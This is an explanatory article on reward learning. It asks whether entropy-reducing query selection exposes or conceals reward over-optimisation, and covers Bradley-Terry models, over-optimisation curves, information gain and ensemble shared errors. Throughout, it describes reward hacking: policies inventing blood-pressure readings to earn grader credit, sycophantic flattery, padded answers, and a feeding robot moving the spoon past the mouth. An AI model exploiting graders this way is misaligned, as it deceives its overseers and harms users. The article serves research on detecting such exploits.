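# Entropy-reducing query selection in reward learning, and whether it exposes or conceals reward over-optimisation

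## Learned rewards, over-optimisation, and what it means for a query to expose it

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers its goal from human judgements instead of pursuing one that a programmer has written down. This suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot define it. People compare samples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict which samples they will prefer, and a second system, the policy, trains to earn high scores from the reward model. When the policy is a language model, the procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

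Human judgements are slow and expensive, so some systems choose which queries to put to people. A query usually asks which of two behaviours is better. A common rule picks the query whose answer should most reduce the system's uncertainty about the reward. The rule measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is large when many rewards seem plausible and small when only a few do. Meanwhile, the policy may be getting better at something the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it happens when training continues past the point where a rising score still means better behaviour. Query selection and policy training use the same reward model, but it is not obvious whether the queries will include the behaviour that the policy exploits.

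### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought reward learning from comparisons to deep neural networks. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. With 900 queries, answered in under an hour, they taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a movement for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

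A comparison contains no number, so the reward model needs some assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It gives each behaviour a hidden score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores predict a 50% preference. A score gap of 2 predicts 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%, and a gap of 4 predicts 98%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Because only differences count, adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore never fix the absolute level of a reward.

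Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Each answer adds a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave A a probability of 88%, the loss is about 0.13 if the human chose A and about 2.1 if the human chose B. The model therefore changes much more after an answer it gave a low probability than after one it gave a high probability.

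To build a reward model for language, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. The reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on.

### Training a policy on the scores

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling: generate n responses and keep the one that the reward model rates highest. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) did early on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) the quantity that the policy maximises for a prompt x and response y is, with λ for the weight of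 the penalty,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The logarithm is positive when a response is more likely under π than under π₀. Its average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved from π₀. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

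The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves towards good behaviour. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work with the exact solution of the trade-off, which real training only approximates. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales. Suppose one response in a thousand contains something the reward model overrates, so that it scores 2 points above all the others. With λ = 1, the odds of such a response grow about sevenfold, and it is still rare. With λ = 0.2, they grow by a factor of 22,000, and about 96% of the policy's output now contains the overrated feature. The reward model had the same error from the start, but it affected hardly any of the starting policy's responses.

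A reward model may have such errors almost anywhere, because its comparisons normally come from the starting model and training pushes the policy away from that model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the reward model as then scoring outputs of a kind it has never seen. In the paper's experiments, repeating the whole cycle with fresh comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it. The errors can be banal. In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. A good test score does not rule such errors out, since *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found in experiments that accuracy on familiar comparisons does not by itself predict how well a reward model will train a policy.

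### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring the damage from over-optimisation takes far more human labels than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against these smaller models. They then graded the policies by the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

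At first both scores rose. Then the gold reward peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors eat it up. In the best-of-n formula the peak lies at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so a later peak. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The KL penalty disappointed: in this set-up it did no more for the gold reward than stopping the training early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

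Random error in the scores would not by itself make true quality fall. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, with equal variance in each, then half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better among the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.

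The gold model is a stand-in for human judgement, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture the problem of human labellers choosing what only appears to be right. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had reported the same pattern with paid labellers two years earlier. Light optimisation improved the summaries, further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the gold-reward curve with open models. They also repeated the experiment with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

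Researchers have since found the curve well beyond its original setting, and some of the newer tests need no gold model because the answers are either right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) reports falling accuracy on a broad academic exam while the reward score of the chosen answers keeps rising. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar decline in methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model. The decline also occurs when responses are graded against written checklists. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions with a cheap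 language model as the grader and had a stronger one mark the same responses at intervals. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's climbed to 72%.

This rise and fall is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives it as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, but that cannot hold for every kind of error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample. A reward model that overrates everything by the same amount ranks responses exactly as the true standard does, so selecting on it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the error favours the behaviour that optimisation makes more common. When it does, the decline can start almost at once. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy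 on a small test set of 84 examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its training reward rose.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most recent large measurement of how much the number of comparisons helps. It used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold gain that a policy could reach grew like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% over that five-hundredfold range. A plain logarithm fits the results for the smallest reward model nearly as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The theory assumes that someone picks the pairs in advance, with no information about the rewards. A learner that chooses its queries based on earlier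 answers breaks this assumption. Aouad and colleagues leave that case, along with tests on human preferences, to future work, so it remains open how much choosing queries well can improve on the slow gains from adding more of them.

### Four conditions for exposure

An exploit is a kind of behaviour that the reward model overrates and that the policy has learned, or could learn, to produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues studied one in a model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients. A second language model, acting as the reward model, graded the notes for completeness and gave credit for recorded vital signs. A note with a plausible but invented blood pressure could therefore score higher than an accurate one. The starting model seldom invented such readings, but training against the grader rewarded it for doing so.

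For a query to expose this exploit, four things must all happen:

1. The candidate pool, the set of behaviours from which queries can come, contains notes with invented readings.
2. The acquisition function, the score by which the learner ranks possible queries, places one of those notes high enough for a human to see it.
3. The human judges the note correctly.
4. Someone acts on the answer, by correcting the reward model or by treating it as an alarm.

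The pool can fail simply because the relevant responses are rare. At the earlier rate of one response in a thousand, 200 pairs drawn from the starting model would have about a one-in-three chance of including any. In an example of what can follow, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, and their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

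Even if the pool contains examples of the exploit, the ranking may keep them from being shown. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. If all three models reward a note for an invented blood pressure reading, their predictions agree, and the pair falls to the bottom of the list. A physician who does see the note may not see the transcript. The reading looks normal, and only the transcript would show that nobody measured the patient's blood pressure.

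Human testers can notice that something is wrong with a model without stopping its release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they had not identified flattery as the fault. Good results from trials with users persuaded the company to go ahead, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts.

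Exposure here means that all four conditions hold. Concealment means that the learner's measured uncertainty falls while nobody is ever asked about the exploit, so it covers only some of the cases where exposure fails. It happens when the pool or the ranking fails, and it is deceptive because the falling uncertainty looks like progress. A physician who sees the invented reading and approves it is a different failure, and arguably a worse one, because the approval becomes evidence in the exploit's favour.

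An entropy-reducing rule selects queries about behaviour whose reward the learner is still uncertain about, while policy training favours behaviour with a high score. The two criteria are separate, so a note can meet both, one or neither. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar text may earn high scores where several reward models extrapolate differently, and the rule would then query the exploit. But if the reward models all learned the same mistake from the same comparisons, the policy can settle on a high score that no query will ever test, while the human answers questions about odd, low-scoring notes that the policy was never going to write. Whether the rule exposes over-optimisation therefore depends on whether the learner is uncertain about the high-scoring behaviour.

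## How an entropy-reducing learner chooses its next question

### Mapping a room

A robot mapping an unfamiliar room faces a simpler version of the same problem, because it has to choose where to look next. Its map is usually an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing an obstacle. In *Combining Geometric and Information-Theoretic Approaches for Multi-Robot Exploration* (2020), as in most such work, a cell the robot has not yet observed has a probability of 0.5. Readings from a laser scanner or depth camera move the probability towards 0 or 1.

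Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains. For a cell with probability p of containing an obstacle, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A cell at 50% has 1 bit of entropy, a cell at 90% has 0.47 bits, and a cell at 100% has none. If the cells are modelled as independent, the map's total entropy is the sum of their entropies.

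Suppose the robot can drive either to a doorway, where it would see 40 cells it has never observed, or to a corner, where it would see 60 cells whose state the map already gives with 90% probability. With a perfect sensor, the view from the doorway removes 40 bits of entropy and the view from the corner removes 28. The robot should go to the doorway, even though it would see less of the floor from there. If the sensor misreads one cell in ten, an unobserved cell still has 0.47 bits of entropy after a reading, so the view from the doorway removes about 21 bits and the view from the corner about 13.

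The sensor reading isn't known in advance, so the calculation averages over the possible readings. Expected information gain, also called mutual information, is the map's current entropy minus its average entropy after the reading. According to *A Survey on Active Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Placed, Strader and colleagues, 2022), this is the most common way to score a robot's possible destinations. Scoring every reachable spot would take too long, so most systems score only a short list, typically places on the border between known and unknown space. A robot, too, can therefore choose only from a pool of candidates.

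A real robot also has to estimate its own position while it builds the map, and both estimates are uncertain. Many systems add the two entropies, but a map has thousands of cells and a position has only a few coordinates, so the map can dominate the total, and engineers have had to set weights by hand. *RAVEN* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a mapping system for drones, keeps the two quantities separate and lets the user decide how much each should count. The number of bits depends on which variables the designer chooses to count, and Placed and colleagues point out that the most informative action for all the variables together may not be the most informative for those that matter to the task.

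### The same rule for rewards

In reward learning, the unknown is a reward function instead of a room, and a human's answer takes the place of the sensor reading. The learner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each reward function θ that it considers. After an answer y, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each θ by P(y | θ), the chance that a human with that reward would give that answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model usually supplies P(y | θ). The expected information gain of a query is then

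gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | y)

This is awkward to compute directly. For every candidate query and every possible answer, the learner would have to update its belief and measure the entropy of a distribution over what may be thousands of parameters. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. It can take the form

P(θ | y) / P(θ) = P(y | θ) / P(y)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over rewards and answers. The left side becomes the gain as defined above. The right side becomes

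gain = H(y) − average of H(y | θ)

A comparison has only two possible answers, so each entropy in this formula is taken over just those two answers, however many parameters the reward has. One comparison can therefore yield at most 1 bit of information.

H(y) is the learner's uncertainty about what the human will answer. It is high when the learner's overall belief about the reward gives both options a similar chance of being chosen. H(y | θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, because people answer inconsistently when two options are close in value. Subtracting it keeps a question from scoring well only because the human has no clear preference, which steers the learner away from questions that the human is likely to find hard, according to its model.

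Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge, not to reach a decision. Training a policy is a way of making decisions, but the formula doesn't refer to the policy. Statisticians still use the measure widely to design experiments, as *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) describes. In 2011 Neil Houlsby and colleagues applied the answer-based version to machine learning, including learning from preferences, and called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The disagreement is between hypotheses, and the gain is high when they make confident predictions that contradict each other.

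For example, a household robot fetches plates, and the learner considers it equally likely that the robot's owner cares about speed or about keeping clear of obstacles. Query A offers a fast path that passes close to a vase and a slow path that stays well away from it. Query B offers two paths with the same speed and clearance.

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the first path if speed matters | 95% | 50% |
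| Chance of choosing the first path if clearance matters | 5% | 50% |
| H(y) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of H(y given θ) | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

The learner cannot predict the answer to either query at all, so H(y) is 1 bit for both. An answer to Query A moves the belief from 50/50 to 95/5, which reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, again a drop of 0.71. An answer to Query B does not change the belief.

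A query also scores zero when the hypotheses agree. If both gave the first path a 95% chance of being chosen, H(y) and the average of H(y | θ) would both be 0.29 bits, so the gain would be zero even if the owner preferred the second path.

### Volume removal

Robotics researchers used a rule called volume removal before they turned to information gain. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) tested the rule on simulated driving and then with real people. Volume removal treats the belief as weight spread over the possible rewards. An answer y multiplies the weight on each reward θ by P(y | θ), which is less than 1, so some weight disappears. The rule picks the query that should remove the most weight, measured before rescaling the total to 1.

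Leaving out the rescaling causes a problem, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, identified. Let P be the learner's overall probability that the human picks the first option. If the human does so, the weight that disappears is 1 − P. If the human picks the second option, it is P. The expected loss of weight is therefore

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P)

This score can never exceed 1/2, and reaches 1/2 whenever P = 1/2. If the human is shown the same trajectory twice, every possible reward gives each copy an even chance, so P = 1/2 and this pointless query gets the maximum score. The human's answer halves all the weights, and rescaling then restores them exactly. In the plate-fetching example, volume removal gives both Query A and Query B the maximum score. Information gain instead gives a pair of identical trajectories the lowest possible score.

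Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attributed this to the numerical search, which tends to get stuck on a query that scores well under the rule but may be more informative than the top-scoring one. They compared the two rules on four simulated robot tasks, and information gain learned the reward faster on all of them. In a user study with 15 people on the simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, they asked each participant 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. They also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions on the two simulated tasks where the researchers asked about it. The rewards in these experiments were weighted sums of a few features chosen by the researchers, much simpler than a neural network that scores text.

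### One query at a time, and when to stop

The best query to ask now depends partly on what the learner will ask later. Finding the best sequence of queries is NP-hard (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*), so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Learners therefore choose greedily, each time taking the query with the largest immediate gain.

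*Asking Easy Questions* included a proof that greedy selection comes close to the best possible sequence of queries. The proof assumed that information gain has diminishing returns. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) corrected this, because the returns diminish only on average and so the guarantee doesn't hold. For example, suppose the learner repeats Query A and the human's answers are independent draws from the same choice probabilities. The expected information gain is 0.71 bits for the first answer and 0.17 for the second. If those two answers agree, the expected gain from a third is only 0.01 bits, but if they conflict, the belief returns to 50/50 and the expected gain is 0.71 bits again. The average over both cases is 0.08 bits, so returns do diminish on average, but a guarantee for a learner that adapts to the answers would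 need them to diminish in every case. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the amount of volume removed, and Query B removes as much volume as Query A.

Asking one question at a time is also slow, since the learner has to update its belief and search for a new query after each answer. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh instead select queries in batches. Taking the queries with the highest individual gains does not work well, because they tend to be near-copies of each other. The individual gains of two copies of Query A add up to 1.43 bits, but asking both yields only 0.88. The researchers therefore choose batches of queries that are both informative and unlike each other.

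The learner can also use the gain to decide when to stop. Each query carries a penalty, in bits, that represents the human's time. The learner asks the query with the largest gain minus penalty, and stops when this difference is negative for every query. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per query, the learner would ask Query A twice and then stop if the answers agreed. The rule depends only on the uncertainty among the rewards in the learner's belief, so the learner can stop even when all of those rewards are wrong.

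Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that stopping at this point is optimal. If the best query is not worth its cost now, diminishing returns mean that no list of further queries will be worth its total cost. But the proof covers only lists fixed in advance, not plans in which the second query depends on the answer to the first. In such a plan, a query that is not worth its cost alone may be worth asking because it makes the next one more informative. The rule can therefore stop too early, for the same reason that the greedy guarantee failed.

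Someone also has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth. For their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set this value based on when the learned reward stopped getting closer to the true one, then tested it on 100 new simulated users. The rule stopped at nearly the right time, but this calibration requires the true reward, which nobody has in a real project.

Mapping robots rarely stop this way. Placed and colleagues list 24 systems, and 11 have a stopping criterion. Six of these stop once they have covered enough of the space, and only one stops when the best remaining destination is no longer useful enough. Coverage is a helpful check on a map because it does not depend on the map's uncertainty. Reward learning has no obvious equivalent, since nobody can say what fraction of all possible responses a set of queries has covered.

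### Approximating the gain for neural networks

The formula for the gain averages over every reward in the belief, but in practice the learner averages over a sample of them. It estimates H(y) by averaging the sampled rewards' predicted probabilities and taking the entropy of the result. It estimates the average of H(y | θ) by computing the entropy for each sampled reward and averaging those entropies. Drawing the sample is easy when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to nonlinear reward functions by approximating the belief with a Gaussian distribution centred on the most probable function.

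Neural networks have too many parameters for this to carry over directly. A bell-shaped belief needs a number for every pair of parameters, to record how their uncertainties are related. For a small network with 5,000 parameters, that is 25 million numbers.

The common workaround is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same answers from different random starting points, and treat them as the sample. Many systems, like that of Christiano and colleagues, then replace the information gain with ensemble disagreement, the variance of the models' predictions. The two measures rank Queries A and B the same way, but they can give different rankings if the learner records only which option each model favours. Two models that give the first option chances of 51% and 49% then count as disagreeing as much as two that give it 95% and 5%, although the query would yield less than a thousandth of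 a bit of information in the first case.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that obtains samples with less computation. It first trains a reward network on eight comparisons, saving the parameters at intervals. It then finds the 200 main directions in which the parameters moved and allows later changes only in those directions. Recording how the 200 uncertainties are related takes only 40,000 numbers. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, updates the belief about the parameters. It shifts the parameters further when the answer was surprising or the belief was uncertain. The learner can then draw 100 sets of parameters from the belief, turn each into a full network, and compute the gain of every pair in the candidate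 pool.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries each. The answers were simulated, and roughly one in ten was wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers as well as or better than four rival methods. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble and over 40 times faster than the most accurate rival. They also compared three acquisition functions. Information gain did best, followed by disagreement, and then H(y) alone, which would rank Query B as high as Query A.

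The benefit of choosing queries was less consistent. Queries chosen by information gain clearly beat random ones for ensembles, but for PreferenceEKF the advantage was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). When Zhou and Biyik switched to crowdsourced answers from real people, no method did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a belief centred on a single reward cannot represent. So choosing queries to reduce entropy does not reliably improve neural reward models, even by the ordinary standard of how many answers they predict correctly.

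These tests also provide little evidence about exploits, because the held-out comparisons came from the same recordings of behaviour as the queries. Policies that Zhou and Biyik trained on the learned rewards performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. But these policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, which gave them little opportunity to discover behaviour that the reward model overrated. Zhou and Biyik leave for future work whether the method can reduce such exploitation and whether it works for reward models the size of large language models.

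### Where the mapping analogy breaks down

The room in these mapping problems stays still. *Bayesian Generalized Kernel Inference for Exploration of Autonomous Robots* (2023), for example, assumes a static grid. If the map shows a gap where there is a wall, the error does not change where the wall is. The robot may well plan a route through the gap because it looks like a short cut, but its sensor will detect the wall when it gets there and the map will improve.

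The grid also shows what the robot has not seen, because every unobserved cell has a probability of 0.5 until a reading changes it. A neural reward model has no such default, and the models in an ensemble may or may not differ on text unlike anything in their training data.

The most important difference is that the policy moves towards the reward model's errors, as in the earlier calculation where a rare flaw grew to fill 96% of the output. A set of queries that covered the starting policy's behaviour well could therefore miss nearly everything the trained policy produces. Unlike the robot, which runs into the wall, the policy receives a high score when it reaches an error, and the error stays in the reward model until a human sees the behaviour and judges it correctly.

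## Why confident errors go unasked

Entropy-reducing queries should expose exploits if the learner is uncertain wherever it has few training comparisons. Exploits lie in those regions because the reward model has had little chance to learn there, and the learner asks where it is uncertain. This argument works for the mapping robot, whose unobserved cells all start at 50%.

Exploits tend to occur where comparisons are sparse. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons of a simulated two-jointed arm reaching for a target, labelled using the true reward. The model ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly. A policy trained on this model learned to fold the arm and spin it faster than it had moved in the training data, and reached the target in only 10% of trials. A policy trained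 on the true reward succeeded in 83%, but the reward model scored the spinning higher.

But an exploit can also grow out of familiar behaviour. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant using comparisons that included some lists. Only about 8% of the answers in those comparisons were lists, among the preferred and the rejected ones alike, yet policy training raised the share in the assistant's own answers to around 50%.

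The learner also selects queries where it is uncertain, more or less by construction, but the measure of uncertainty matters. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried choosing the pairs of summaries for which the reward model could least predict which summary people would prefer. This worked no better than choosing at random, and they suspect that it favoured pairs on which people answer inconsistently. Choosing by information gain corrects for this inconsistency.

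The weak step is the claim that thin data make the learner uncertain.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

In the example of the household robot that fetches plates, the learner again considers two rewards equally likely, one for speed and one for clearance from obstacles. Policy training finds a fast path that stays well clear of obstacles, but the robot tilts the plate so far that the food slides off. Query C pairs this path with one that is slower and passes closer to obstacles but keeps the plate level. Neither reward depends on what happens to the food, so both score the tilted path higher, and under either one the learner predicts a 95% chance that the owner will choose it. The owner would pick the level path, because the food stays on the plate.

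Query D offers the same two paths, but the learner also assigns a 2% probability to a third reward, for keeping the plate level.

| | Query C | Query D |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in speed, clearance and a level plate | 50%, 50%, none | 49%, 49%, 2% |
| Chance of choosing the tilted path if speed or clearance matters | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of choosing the tilted path if a level plate matters | not considered | 5% |
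| H(y) | 0.286 bits | 0.358 bits |
| Average of H(y given θ) | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.072 bits |

For Query D, the learner's overall probability that the owner picks the tilted path is

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932

The entropy of a 93.2% chance is 0.358 bits. Knowing the true reward would still leave 0.286 bits of entropy, whichever reward it was, because 5% and 95% chances have the same entropy. The difference is 0.072 bits, about a tenth of what Query A offers, so Query D comes after Query A.

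Yet one answer to Query D could change a great deal. If the owner picks the level path, Bayes' rule raises the belief in the third reward to

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.28

A second such answer would take it to 88%. The expected gain is small only because the learner gives such an answer a 6.8% chance. For a hypothesis this improbable, the gain is roughly proportional to the learner's belief in it, so at a belief of 0.1% the expected gain from Query D would be only 0.004 bits. The learner therefore ranks the query lower the more firmly it has rejected the correct hypothesis.

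Query C is worse. If somebody asked it anyway and the owner picked the level path, Bayes' rule would multiply the learner's belief in each reward by 0.05, and rescaling would return both to 50%. The learner's beliefs would not change, even though it had given that answer only a 5% chance.

The Bradley-Terry formula produces this kind of agreement whenever the hypotheses agree on the direction of an effect and differ only on its size. Suppose one hypothesis values each extra hundred words of an answer at 0.5 points and another, equally likely, at 1.5 points. If two answers differ by a hundred words, the hypotheses give the longer one a 62% and an 82% chance of winning, and the expected information gain from the query is 0.035 bits. If they differ by a thousand words, the chances are 99.3% and nearly 100%, and the gain drops to 0.003 bits. So as a policy writes longer answers, the learner expects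 to gain less from asking about length, even if people stopped wanting the extra words much earlier.

A rule based on score variance would instead select the longer answer for a query, because the two hypotheses now differ by 10 points rather than 1. But if the human rejected the longer answer, the learner would conclude only that the right value was 0.5 points per hundred words.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

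An ensemble is supposed to supply the missing third hypothesis. Whether it does depends on how much its members differ, and they usually have a lot in common. Coste and colleagues built theirs by training five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data.

Even so, best-of-n sampling showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500 when it ranked responses by the lowest of the five scores, or by a combined score that penalised disagreement. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to avoid it. However, the stated condition for using the lowest score is that at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate the response.

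Gleave and Irving had already found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error. They trained a reward model on the full set of human comparisons and treated its probability for each pair as correct. They then trained ensembles on some of its answers and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Choosing queries by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. They attributed these results to the members' shared pretraining and speculated that ensembles with thousands of members might work.

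Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Ensembles did better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. On the summarisation task, with the largest models, best-of-n responses beat the starting model's in 90% of cases when selected by an ensemble with varied pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

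But policies still found exploits, such as the lists, that all five members of the varied ensembles rewarded. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles are good at measuring uncertainty around the boundary between better and worse responses, but training can push the policy far from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

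Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Suppose each of J reward models scores a response at its true quality plus a shared error c plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

An error that all the models share does not affect their disagreement. If four models have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.075 and the error variance of their average is 1.025. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, their disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.75, but the error variance of their average is 0.25. A learner that ranked queries by disagreement would ask the human about the responses that the average already scored more accurately.

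No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If each response's true quality were higher by some amount, and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting shared error takes either evidence from outside the ensemble or extra assumptions. In reward learning, the human provides that outside evidence, but the acquisition function, which is computed from the scores, determines what the human sees.

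Shared error is also large in practice. In Afrin and Shihab's test of existing reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem when training a policy with several language-model evaluators instead of one. The reward became smoother, but it kept rising after accuracy on school mathematics problems had begun to fall, because the policy had found answers that all of the evaluators overrated.

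### Features that go together in the comparisons

Reward models with no shared pretraining can also make the same error if the comparisons point them all to the wrong feature. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly every recording, the spoon approaches from in front of the face, so moving towards the mouth also means moving further back. The reward model learned to reward moving further back. Its policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, and the reward model scored this above feeding the patient.

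Those recordings would push any model trained on them toward the same mistake. A high test score would not rule the mistake out, because the two features are also correlated in the held-out recordings. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

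Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested whether information gain can separate such features. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate coincidences. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. When recordings show it walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to value still water anywhere.

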